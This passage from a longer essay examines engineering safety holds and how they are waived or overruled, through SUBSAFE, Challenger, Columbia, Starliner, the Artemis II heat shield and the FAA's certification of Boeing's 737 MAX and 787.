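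The Navy can also withdraw a submarine's clearance to dive if the crew or shipyard misses a required periodic inspection of critical parts. When anyone opens a certified system for repair, the people who authorise, perform and check the work must sign for it before the system counts as certified again.

Only engineers with formal authority over a technical area can approve waivers. They have to identify the risk and discuss it with the programme manager and the safety office. The Navy's chief engineering directorate makes the final decision on technical requirements, but it has given some shipyards written authority to accept small departures within fixed limits, partly because it had fewer staff of its own. The separation is less clear in daily work than on an organisation chart. *Technical Authority*, a paper about controlling weight on a major submarine programme, discusses where the arrangement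 works, where it fails, and how the two sides reach compromises.

The Navy audits both submarines and organisations. For a submarine, auditors check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment. For a shipyard or an engineering office, they check whether its procedures can produce work fit to certify. A typical team has twenty to thirty people, about 80% of them from other organisations in the programme. These auditors know where to look for problems, and they bring useful ideas back to their own organisations. They may also be lenient with colleagues who will one day audit them, although the rest of the team comes from headquarters.

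### Submarine losses before and after 1963

*Engineering a Safer World* lists fifteen US submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, including *Thresher*, while Sullivan counts sixteen. By either count, the Navy lost about one every three years. From then until 2010 it lost one more, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* did not have a SUBSAFE certificate, so the Navy lost no certified submarine in that period.

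*Scorpion* had no certificate because the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, had allowed a shortened overhaul in 1967 and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. The Navy was under Cold War pressure to return submarines to service quickly, and SUBSAFE's stricter standards had added to the delays by making some critical parts scarce, including seawater piping. The yard did not install the new emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, although the old type had failed on *Thresher*. Programme managers and shipyards had to obey the hold, but the Chief of Naval Operations could set it aside.

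But that decision probably did not cause the loss of *Scorpion*. A later study of the wreckage concluded that one of her own torpedoes most likely exploded inside the torpedo room. SUBSAFE does not cover weapons, so her loss is poor evidence for or against the programme.

The rate of submarine losses had already fallen by half before SUBSAFE existed. Twelve of the fifteen earlier losses happened before the end of 1944. From 1945 until *Thresher*, the Navy lost three submarines in about eighteen years, or one every six years. At the long-run rate, it would have lost about fifteen more between 1963 and 2010, compared with about eight at the postwar rate.

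One loss is still far below eight, so something other than luck probably changed. SUBSAFE is a good candidate, but nuclear submarines also replaced diesel ones over those decades, and *Thresher* was the first nuclear submarine the Navy had lost. A count of losses per year also does not account for how many submarines the Navy had or how often they dived. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from the Navy. Sullivan was the admiral in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, Leveson thanks a rear admiral for his insights, and Navy staff reviewed NASA's report for accuracy.

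A collision in January 2005 gives more direct evidence. USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one man, injuring several and badly damaging the bow. But the hull and recovery systems that SUBSAFE was meant to protect worked. The pressure hull held, the emergency blow system brought the submarine up, and she returned to port under her own power. Nobody can say whether an uncertified submarine of the same class would have survived.

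### A licensed engineer's seal

A licensed engineer can sometimes stop a project alone, whereas the Navy needs a large organisation to run its holds. In the United States, officials will not approve plans for many buildings and public works without a licensed engineer's seal. If the engineer refuses, the owner has to change the design or find another engineer who will seal it. Engineers who seal unsafe work can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to refuse that the client cannot take away.

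Much hazardous engineering does not require a seal. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets engineers work without a licence on their employer's own products or equipment. The engineer who found the sticky relief valve may therefore have no seal to withhold.

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires engineers who are overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Notifying someone does not stop the work, but it can bring in a person with the power to stop it. It also makes it harder for the decision-maker to claim later that nobody knew.

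### A veto that works in one direction

Most federally regulated research on people at US universities and hospitals needs approval from a review board. Under the federal regulation *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), an institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not approved. The same rule applies to research that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

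If the chemical plant had this rule, the manager could cancel Monday's start for any reason, but nobody in management could override the engineer's refusal to start. Under the same rule, a dean who wants the grant money can only ask the researchers to change the study until the board accepts it. The rule does not help a researcher whose good study the board wrongly rejects.

The review board must also have the authority to suspend a study that is already running, if the researchers break its conditions or if people suffer unexpected serious harm. HHS, the US health department, has enforced the veto at that stage too. In one case where a board had voted to suspend research, the department's letter to the institution included a finding headed "Approval of Research Not Approved by the IRB". (IRB stands for institutional review board.)

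An institution can avoid the veto more easily by never submitting the research to the board. HHS lists five letters from 2013 to 2020 in which it found that institutions had carried out research without the board's review or approval. Two of the letters went to the same university.

### When everyone has to sign

Some plants require every participant in a start-up review to sign before the process can run, which formally gives each of them a veto. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, has a teaching case about how one such veto failed.

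A project at the plant was several weeks late. At the final review meeting, the engineering representative doubted that the operators could run the modified process safely and asked for more face-to-face training. He also said the maintenance staff did not fully understand their new inspection tasks. The others thought the existing training was enough. The engineer would not sign, and the meeting ended without permission to start.

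The project manager and two colleagues then went to see the engineer's manager. The project manager said the engineer was just being argumentative and had caused last-minute delays before. The engineering manager agreed to sign in the engineer's place.

The engineer may have been wrong about the training, and the case does not end with an accident. But the form ended up fully signed even though the representative who attended the review still objected. None of the people who wanted to start had to answer his argument, name an unmet requirement or accept a risk in writing. If the engineering manager had granted a waiver, the record would at least have included the disagreement. A plant could prevent this kind of substitution by letting a refusal go to a more senior engineer only if that engineer hears the objection first-hand and writes down why it is mistaken.

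### How holds wear out

The engineer in that case lost his veto because his boss could exercise it for him. Money can also put a reviewer under pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, cites a 1990 GAO warning that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA did not centralise the funding, and the problem remained thirteen years later. A programme that funds its own safety reviewers can put pressure on them without making threats, because they know it controls their budget.

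The Navy has not fully separated these roles either. After a major overhaul, the official who certifies the submarine also heads the directorate that contains the safety office and the technical representative. Final authority over technical requirements is held outside that directorate, which gives those engineers some protection if they refuse approval.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the Aerospace Corporation as an example of stronger independence. This government-funded research centre checks US Air Force launches and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that a rocket is ready. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this review and 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have used different rockets and accepted different risks, so these figures do not show that the review caused the whole difference.

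Waivers can weaken a hold even when the reviewers are independent. They are supposed to be exceptions, so if engineers keep waiving the same requirement, it may be too strict, and the technical authority should then change it for everyone. If it isn't too strict, the repeated waivers gradually add risk, and nobody has decided that the total is acceptable. The Navy changed its original submarine safety criteria 37 times in eleven years, and it later used maintenance data to relax some very cautious maintenance plans from the late 1960s. Changing a requirement takes longer than granting a waiver, but people can still treat the changed requirement as binding. The Columbia investigators found that NASA had documented its requirements as clearly as the Navy but waived them more easily.

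Timing matters as well. A submarine takes about five years to build, and a reviewer who first sees the evidence in the last month would have to be very brave to refuse approval. Justice Douglas worried about this momentum in his dissent in the Fermi 1 case. The Navy reduces it by certifying the design, materials, fabrication and testing separately, and by keeping government inspectors at the shipyard. For overhauls, NASA reported that planners wrote and reviewed all the instructions for the first sixty days of work before the submarine arrived. An engineer who found a mistake then could have it corrected without delaying anyone. By contrast, the engineer in the start-up case raised his concerns about training at the last meeting, when the project was already late.

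Reviewers can also get used to approving work. In the mid-1980s, after more than twenty years without losing a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, the Navy examined the whole programme because of a series of incidents and poor audit results. According to Sullivan, the reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals. The rules for stopping a submarine had not weakened, but until 1986 the Navy had audited only individual submarines, not the organisations that built and certified them, and had assumed that a follow-up audit would find nothing new.

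The Navy responded by auditing every level of the programme, including its own headquarters, every two years. Staff also attend annual training on the loss of *Thresher*, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Before *Columbia* was lost, NASA believed that its staff were willing to stop work. It told the accident investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem. But the investigators found that the shuttle's safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. In 2002, the year before the accident, a task force had warned that NASA had no truly independent safety office with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed giving such an office one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight.

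## How NASA overruled its engineers and what it changed

In 1986 NASA's contractors already had something close to a veto over shuttle launches. Before each flight, every major contractor had to certify in writing that its part of the vehicle was ready. NASA's project managers at the field centres, the shuttle programme manager, and an associate administrator at headquarters then reviewed the certificates in turn.

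On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, sent NASA a written recommendation not to launch *Challenger* in the next morning's cold. Before midnight it sent a second recommendation, this time to launch. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The fullest account of that evening is the testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

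### A limit of 53 degrees

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of a booster. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside pulled the joint slightly open. The first ring had to move and seal the gap within a fraction of a second, before hot gas could get through. The second ring was a backup, but tests had shown that it could lose contact with the metal as the gap widened. So from December 1982, NASA listed the seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

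Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber sealing rings would move too slowly in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, said it would be like shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the first ring took too long to seal, the second might no longer be able to seal either.

The coldest launch before *Challenger*'s was in January 1985. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings were at 53 °F (12 °C) during that launch. Engineers later found blackened grease between the rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the first ring. The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was about 26 °F (−3 °C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA wait until the O-rings were at least 53 °F.

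The evidence for this limit was thin. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75 °F, and when NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He answered that the damage on the colder flight was much worse, and that he had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved. The limit of 53 °F was the lowest temperature anyone had tried, and nobody had calculated that the seal would fail below it.

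A reasonable manager could therefore question the 53 °F figure. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said he understood why NASA challenged it, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40 °F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was supposed to tolerate. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, replied that the 40 °F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55 °F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any weather.

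### From a refusal to an approval

Thiokol had signed its certificate for this flight on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings, so no missing paperwork stood in the way of the launch. But the new recommendation still worked much like a hold. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, told Thiokol that he was "appalled" by its reasoning. He added that he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. To launch in the morning, the managers at Marshall needed Thiokol to change its position, and it did so in these steps:

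1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised its concern on a first conference call. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that the company wanted a delay, and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed study. He decided not to tell Aldrich.
2. On a second call, from about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol presented its charts and the 53-degree limit. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the reasoning on which the shuttle had been flying. He regarded the limit as a new launch rule, proposed on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights, and one that might delay the next launch until April.
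3. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. (McDonald testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied it.)
4. In the private discussion, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching once more, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then settled the matter without polling the engineers.
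5. At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Hardy's request, Kilminster put the recommendation in writing and signed it.
6. Shortly before midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about a different problem, the rough seas facing the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings.

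The silence in the fifth step did not mean the engineers had changed their minds. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah and disagreed with parts of the new position as Kilminster read it out. But he thought he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer. At the launch site, McDonald kept urging the NASA managers there to delay the launch. They told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity.

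Thiokol's managers had technical reasons. Tests had shown that an O-ring could seal with a large piece cut out of it, which suggested that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. If it failed anyway, they expected the second ring to be in position to seal. But the engineers mainly worried that a cold ring would move too late, and a test on a damaged ring gives little evidence about that.

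### Proving that the seal would fail

Before a launch, a contractor normally has to show that its hardware is ready. Lund told the Rogers Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol's people tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, but could not. Lund said he realised only days later that the roles had switched.

The change mattered so much because the data on the O-rings were inconclusive. When a contractor has to show that a cold launch is safe, inconclusive data are enough to stop it. Thiokol's engineers instead had to show that the launch was dangerous, and because they could not, *Challenger* could launch without anyone showing that it was safe.

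Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met the standard. They were right about the danger, but they could not have proved that all the joints would fail, because only one failed the next morning and five others held in the same cold.

The officials with the final say did not know of Thiokol's objections. Aldrich, associate administrator Jesse Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the launch site all testified that nobody had told them. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known of the temperature limit. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two teams had resolved it. He was outside the chain that approved launches and did not tell Moore or Aldrich.

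Mulloy defended his silence by saying that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, so the launch broke no rule and needed no waiver. In his view, the problem belonged at his level and had been solved there. Aldrich disagreed, since the programme's requirements told managers to report critical problems upwards. But Mulloy's defence shows a weakness of any hold that depends on written requirements. An engineer who notices a danger that no written limit covers cannot invoke the hold and has to persuade people instead.

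Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and to accommodate a major customer. NASA's top officials never heard the recommendation, so strictly speaking they did not overrule anyone.

### How damage to the seals became acceptable

A more formal restriction had already failed. In July 1985, after an inspection showed that hot gas had got past the first O-ring and eroded the second, NASA placed a constraint on further shuttle launches. Mulloy was responsible for both imposing and waiving the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

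The problem went beyond the O-rings. After the Challenger accident, a National Research Council committee audited how NASA justified flying with parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The justifications seemed biased towards proving that a design was safe, and sometimes left out significant evidence against it. NASA was also waiving an average of two launch rules per launch. The committee recommended that NASA make a list of rules that nobody could waive, and that the list include most launch rules.

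The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of this drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calling the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage the design did not allow for, study it, conclude that there is still enough margin and record it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flies again. When it comes back safely, they begin to treat that amount of damage as normal and compare the next, slightly worse case with the last flight instead of the original design. They follow the review procedures throughout, so nobody feels that they are breaking a rule. On Vaughan's account, the managers were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

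Some of the testimony fits this well. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying "under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions like those of earlier flights. When Aldrich looked through the files afterwards, he found that the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the reports that should have alerted him to it did not exist.

The main objection to Vaughan's account is that it lets the managers off too lightly. If everyone had come to see the damage as normal, it is hard to explain why some of Thiokol's engineers wrote about the joint with growing concern and frustration in 1985, or why four managers had to finish the discussion without the engineers before Thiokol could recommend launching. In the Rogers Commission's view, managers had contained a problem they should have reported. Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for the years of waivers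 than for the evening before the launch, when the engineers closest to the joint said they no longer considered the situation normal.

### *Columbia* and the pictures nobody took

The commission asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. In July 1986 NASA set up a safety office at headquarters and abolished the post of Chief Engineer. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the new office's head never got that authority.

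NASA then signed a contract in 1996 that put a single company in charge of shuttle operations, and it dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an expert group that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

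In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team had to assess the damage. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing, but they sent their request through engineering managers at the Johnson Space Center instead of the Mission Management Team, which was running the flight. The chair of the Mission Management Team looked for someone with a formal requirement for pictures, found nobody, and stopped an enquiry that other staff had already opened with the military. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

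The engineers were in the same position as Thiokol's. They had to show that the wing might be dangerously damaged to justify the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. But NASA had wanted Thiokol's agreement before it launched. *Columbia* was already in orbit and had to come down, so the managers didn't need the Debris Assessment Team's signature, and leaving its request unanswered had the same effect as refusing it.

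The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, but that its remit was "fuzzy". It considered the team's lack of connection to the mission's managers the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Without pictures, nobody had a reason to attempt a repair or a rescue, though pictures alone would not have saved the crew.

The Board named schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident, along with years of tight budgets and reliance on past success in place of engineering tests. Much of that pressure came from the timetable for building the International Space Station. The safety staff, whose budgets came from the programmes they checked, did not push back against it. The Board heard repeatedly in briefings that foam strikes had never raised a safety-of-flight issue.

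### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Board studied the Navy's SUBSAFE as a model and recommended an independent technical engineering authority. NASA adopted a broader version. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* list three authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. The engineering authority passes from the Chief Engineer, a post NASA had by then restored, down to named people at each level. It is funded separately from the project.

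The most important change concerns waivers. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, a project must apply to the technical authority at the relevant level to depart from one of that authority's requirements. A booster manager could no longer waive this kind of constraint on his own, as one had done six times in a row.

NASA also created a formal route for people who disagree with a decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets three conditions: the disagreement must rest on sound reasons, the person must consider it important enough for higher management to review, and the person must ask for it to be recorded. Someone who would have done the job differently but can accept the decision does not qualify. A memo by NASA (2020) renamed the process "formal dissent" and described how a case moves up the management chain, to the Administrator if necessary. Boisjoly could have used such a route in 1986,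 but he would have had to start it from a contractor's office at eleven at night, with the launch scheduled for the next morning.

The manager, rather than the technical authority, still makes the decision. After *Challenger*, the National Research Council's committee argued that only the managers running a programme can balance its goals against its risks, and that safety staff should assess the risks and check that the controls are in place. NASA kept that division of roles. Under NPR 7120.5, its rulebook for space flight projects, the responsible manager formally accepts the residual risk, but needs the technical authority's agreement. When people's lives are at stake, those who will take the risk, or their representative, must also consent.

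| Part of the system | Its force |
|---|---|
| A requirement that the technical authority owns | Binding on the project unless the technical authority grants a waiver |
| The technical authority's refusal to accept a residual risk | Binding on the project manager until more senior officials settle the disagreement |
| A formal dissent | Advisory, but higher management must review it and decide |
| A recommendation from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Advisory |

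The safeguards in the second and third rows are weaker than they look. The rulebook has allowed a manager to proceed "at risk" while a disagreement with the technical authority is still being escalated, provided that the next level of management knows. The Administrator has the final say inside NASA and can decide against the engineers, just as the Chief of Naval Operations could send *Scorpion* to sea. The system's main achievement is that the Administrator should at least know when he is overruling them.

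Separate funding has also been hard to maintain. In 2018, fifteen years after *Columbia*, NASA's senior management was still planning to define the minimum technical authority that needed independent funding and to find out where that funding was missing (NASA decision memo, 2018).

### Starliner comes home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first flight with a crew. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time it could not move forward. Four recovered, and it docked safely. The astronauts had planned to stay for one or two weeks. NASA spent the summer deciding whether they could go home in Starliner, and in September brought it back empty. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

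NASA chose the cautious option even though it embarrassed a major contractor and kept two people in orbit for about nine months, which suggested that the reformed system was working. But an investigation that NASA (2026) released in February found that the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

Some of those decisions came before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving that problem, according to passages of the investigation quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* adds that the propulsion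 system lacked the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in the design, and nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

The schedule made such problems harder to fix. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within half a year of a planned launch date. A team that close to a planned launch always seems to have too little time to redesign anything, even if the launch then slips by years.

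During the summer the burden of proof shifted again. Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One said that arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling in the meetings. The managers published no agenda, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that would decide how the crew would return.

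The investigation shows how badly the argument went, but is less clear about why the engineers' doubts prevailed this time. Two differences from 1986 probably helped. The debate lasted for weeks, long enough for NASA to test thrusters on the ground in New Mexico, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening. The astronauts also had another way home, so refusing to use Starliner did not strand them for good.

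The return flight partly supports the decision. The capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would have survived the trip. But another thruster, in the crew module, failed on the way down, leaving only one backup for that direction of movement. Losing that backup would have killed anyone aboard, and NASA did not yet understand the vehicle's thrusters.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticised NASA for not declaring the thruster failures a mishap or a "high visibility close call" while Starliner was at the station. A declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for a long period, panel member Charlie Precourt said, as *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports. Engineers who disagree with a decision can't escalate their objections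 if nobody knows who is responsible for it.

NASA has since classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Administrator Jared Isaacman has promised not to put another crew on Starliner until engineers find and correct the technical causes. The promise is self-imposed, and a later Administrator could drop it.

### Flying Artemis II with the old heat shield

The Orion capsule, which carries astronauts to the Moon and back, flew without a crew on Artemis I in 2022. Its heat shield unexpectedly lost chunks of charred material during re-entry. By the time NASA understood the cause, it had already installed the same kind of shield on the capsule for Artemis II, Orion's first flight with a crew.

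NASA decided to keep the heat shield and change the capsule's return path. On Artemis I, the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then made its final descent. For Artemis II, mission planners chose a gentler version of this manoeuvre to avoid the heating that had caused the damage. Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, told National Geographic for *Artemis II's last test* that some charred material might still come off, though less than before.

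Scientific American reported that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, objected that NASA should first test the new path without a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that NASA appointed to review the problem. He told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that this was a "deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but he thought NASA understood the problem well enough to fly. NASA argued that changing how it made the heat shield material would bring new uncertainties.

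Outsiders had trouble judging who was right. NASA heavily redacted the independent team's report before publishing it, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*. In January 2026 Isaacman, the new Administrator, invited Camarda and Olivas to question the agency's experts. A press account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* says he told them at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. The critics got answers, but the meeting came too late to have much chance of changing the plan.

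Even so, this decision differed greatly from the one in 1986. The Administrator heard the objection directly from the person making it. NASA had spent about two years investigating the damage before accepting the shield, and it treated the damage as a fault to correct on later capsules. It also changed the flight to reduce the stress on the suspect part, whereas *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any shuttle before it. Camarda's objection still holds, because the shield's performance on the new path was only a prediction when four people flew it.

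Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026, and the first inspection showed less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). This is good evidence that the new re-entry path helped, but much weaker evidence that the risk was acceptable, since the shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster.

### A panel that can only advise

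The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel watched all of this but had no power to stop it. The panel examines NASA's programmes, holds public meetings and makes recommendations. Up to four of its nine members can be NASA employees, though few have been. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes in its cover letter that a 2005 statute requires the panel to report to Congress as well as to the NASA Administrator. The panel can therefore tell Congress, which funds NASA, things that NASA may not want it to hear.

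The panel's review can also come after NASA has made its decision. NASA had already decided to fly Artemis II with the existing heat shield when the panel wrote, in a passage that the journalist Leonard David quotes, that it had not yet reviewed the engineering details or the risk assessment. A reviewer with the power to impose a hold could have made NASA wait for that review.

The panel's recommendations have had mixed results. NASA reclassified the Starliner flight two months after panel members publicly criticised the missing declaration, but NASA's own investigators had also recommended the change, so the panel was not solely responsible for it. The panel warned in its 2023 report that Artemis III, then planned as the programme's first crewed landing, would attempt too many things for the first time. ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* reports that the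 panel was still raising this concern in December 2025. When the panel formally asked NASA to re-examine the mission's objectives in its next annual report, Isaacman replied in a NASA statement that the agency was already on the path to change.

The same annual report listed technical authority among the sources of NASA's biggest safety challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts were shrinking the agency's workforce to its smallest since 1960. NASA was also buying more of its spaceflight as a service from private companies. The Starliner investigators had named NASA's "hands-off approach" to such contracts as a root cause, because it left the agency without enough data about the spacecraft. Without that data, NASA's engineers may not know that a vehicle needs a waiver, and the technical authority then can't refuse it.

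## Aircraft certification and the overruled specialist

NASA runs its own missions and decides whether they are safe enough to fly. With airliners, a company builds the aircraft and the FAA decides whether it may carry passengers. That decision binds the manufacturer, but the FAA engineers who examine the design only advise the managers who make the decision.

### How a design gets its certificate

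A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA "shall" issue one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the safety standards. Managers therefore can't withhold a certificate just because they prefer a different design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely.

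The manufacturer has to show that its design complies, usually through tests and analysis. If the design doesn't meet a standard, the manufacturer must point to other features that give an "equivalent level of safety", and the FAA must agree. This resembles a waiver, except that the manufacturer has to make up for the unmet requirement.

When a question needs a ruling during certification, the FAA writes an issue paper, which can set out how the company may show compliance. FAA specialists can refuse to concur with the paper, but managers may adopt it anyway.

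### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA delegates most of the checking. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress has encouraged this. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a company's own employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a design comply.

Boeing has about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. An international review team found that the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives. These numbers come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

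Before ODA, the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who worked at Boeing under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that people used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Under ODA, Boeing appoints and manages the representatives, and its managers and advisers stand between them and the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

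### A rudder cable near the engines

United flight 232 crashed at Sioux City because fragments of its tail engine cut the hydraulic lines to its control surfaces. FAA regulations require manufacturers to design aircraft to minimise the danger from a bursting engine. On the 737, one vulnerable part is a cable that controls the rudder.

In 1997 the FAA accepted the cable on an earlier generation of the 737, but it warned Boeing in writing that new engines or more thrust would reopen the question. The 737 MAX had new, larger engines. In 2014 a manager in the FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate wrote that Boeing had not protected the cable adequately. Boeing replied that changes would be impractical and raised the possible effect on "resources and program schedules". The directorate rejected this answer and said it would require Boeing to protect the cable.

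The FAA then changed its position. In March 2016 it completed an issue paper that gave Boeing a chance to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to concur. DeFazio and Larsen (2019), the two congressmen who led the House investigation, wrote to the FAA that their staff had heard this was virtually unprecedented.

The paper also mentioned the older engine's "excellent" record and said the FAA expected the new engine to burst just as rarely. DeFazio and Larsen called this "nonsensical" because the new engine was still unproven, though they acknowledged that the statement was not part of a formal finding of compliance. The statement also missed the point of the regulation, which is about how the designer has protected the aircraft in case an engine does burst.

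The dispute went to the FAA's internal safety review process. An oversight board brought in four more FAA engineers and two managers to examine it. In January 2017 this panel concluded that the FAA did not have enough information to find the design compliant. It also identified two design changes it considered practical. The board agreed and sent the panel's report to the certification managers for a decision.

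The FAA certified the MAX in March, and an airline began flying passengers on it in May. The directorate did not formally uphold the issue paper until the end of June. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who served on the oversight board, told Congress that the managers had replied that the deciding authority had considered the board's recommendations and the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. The House staff counted 18 FAA officials who had recommended a different outcome: 13 technical specialists, four managers and a pilot.

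The specialists' objection did not stop the aircraft from entering service before they received a final answer. That answer dealt with procedure, although the panel had raised an engineering question. If the FAA had needed to justify its refusal on grounds like OSHA's, its managers would have had to explain why the two design changes were infeasible or unnecessary.

Neither of the later MAX crashes involved the rudder cable, but that is weak evidence that the cable is safe. The specialists were worried about what would happen if an engine burst, which is rare.

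### Forty sets of wings without the foil

More than half of the Boeing 787 is carbon-fibre composite, which does not conduct electricity well. Boeing originally put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current and heat from a lightning strike and keep them from igniting the fuel inside. A special condition for the 787 required Boeing to show that such an ignition was extremely improbable.

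In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary. It built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing formally rejected the new design because its experts thought removing the foil increased the risk of igniting a fuel tank. Boeing appealed, and on 1 March FAA managers reversed the decision.

The events of that week are disputed. According to DeFazio and Larsen, a Boeing official reportedly said at a meeting on 27 February that company employees had discussed the issue with the FAA's Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety. Ali Bahrami, who held that post, told House staff that he knew nothing about it until the committee raised it in November.

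The evidence about schedule pressure comes from inside the FAA. In June 2019 one expert wrote to colleagues that Boeing was "rushing the certification so they can deliver" aircraft. Another objected that managers were delegating the system safety assessment to Boeing because the FAA could not keep up with the delivery schedule. An FAA official told House staff that building the wings first had strengthened Boeing's position because the company could say that scrapping them would cost millions of dollars and delay deliveries. This is the official's account of the pressure and does not establish what Boeing argued in its appeal.

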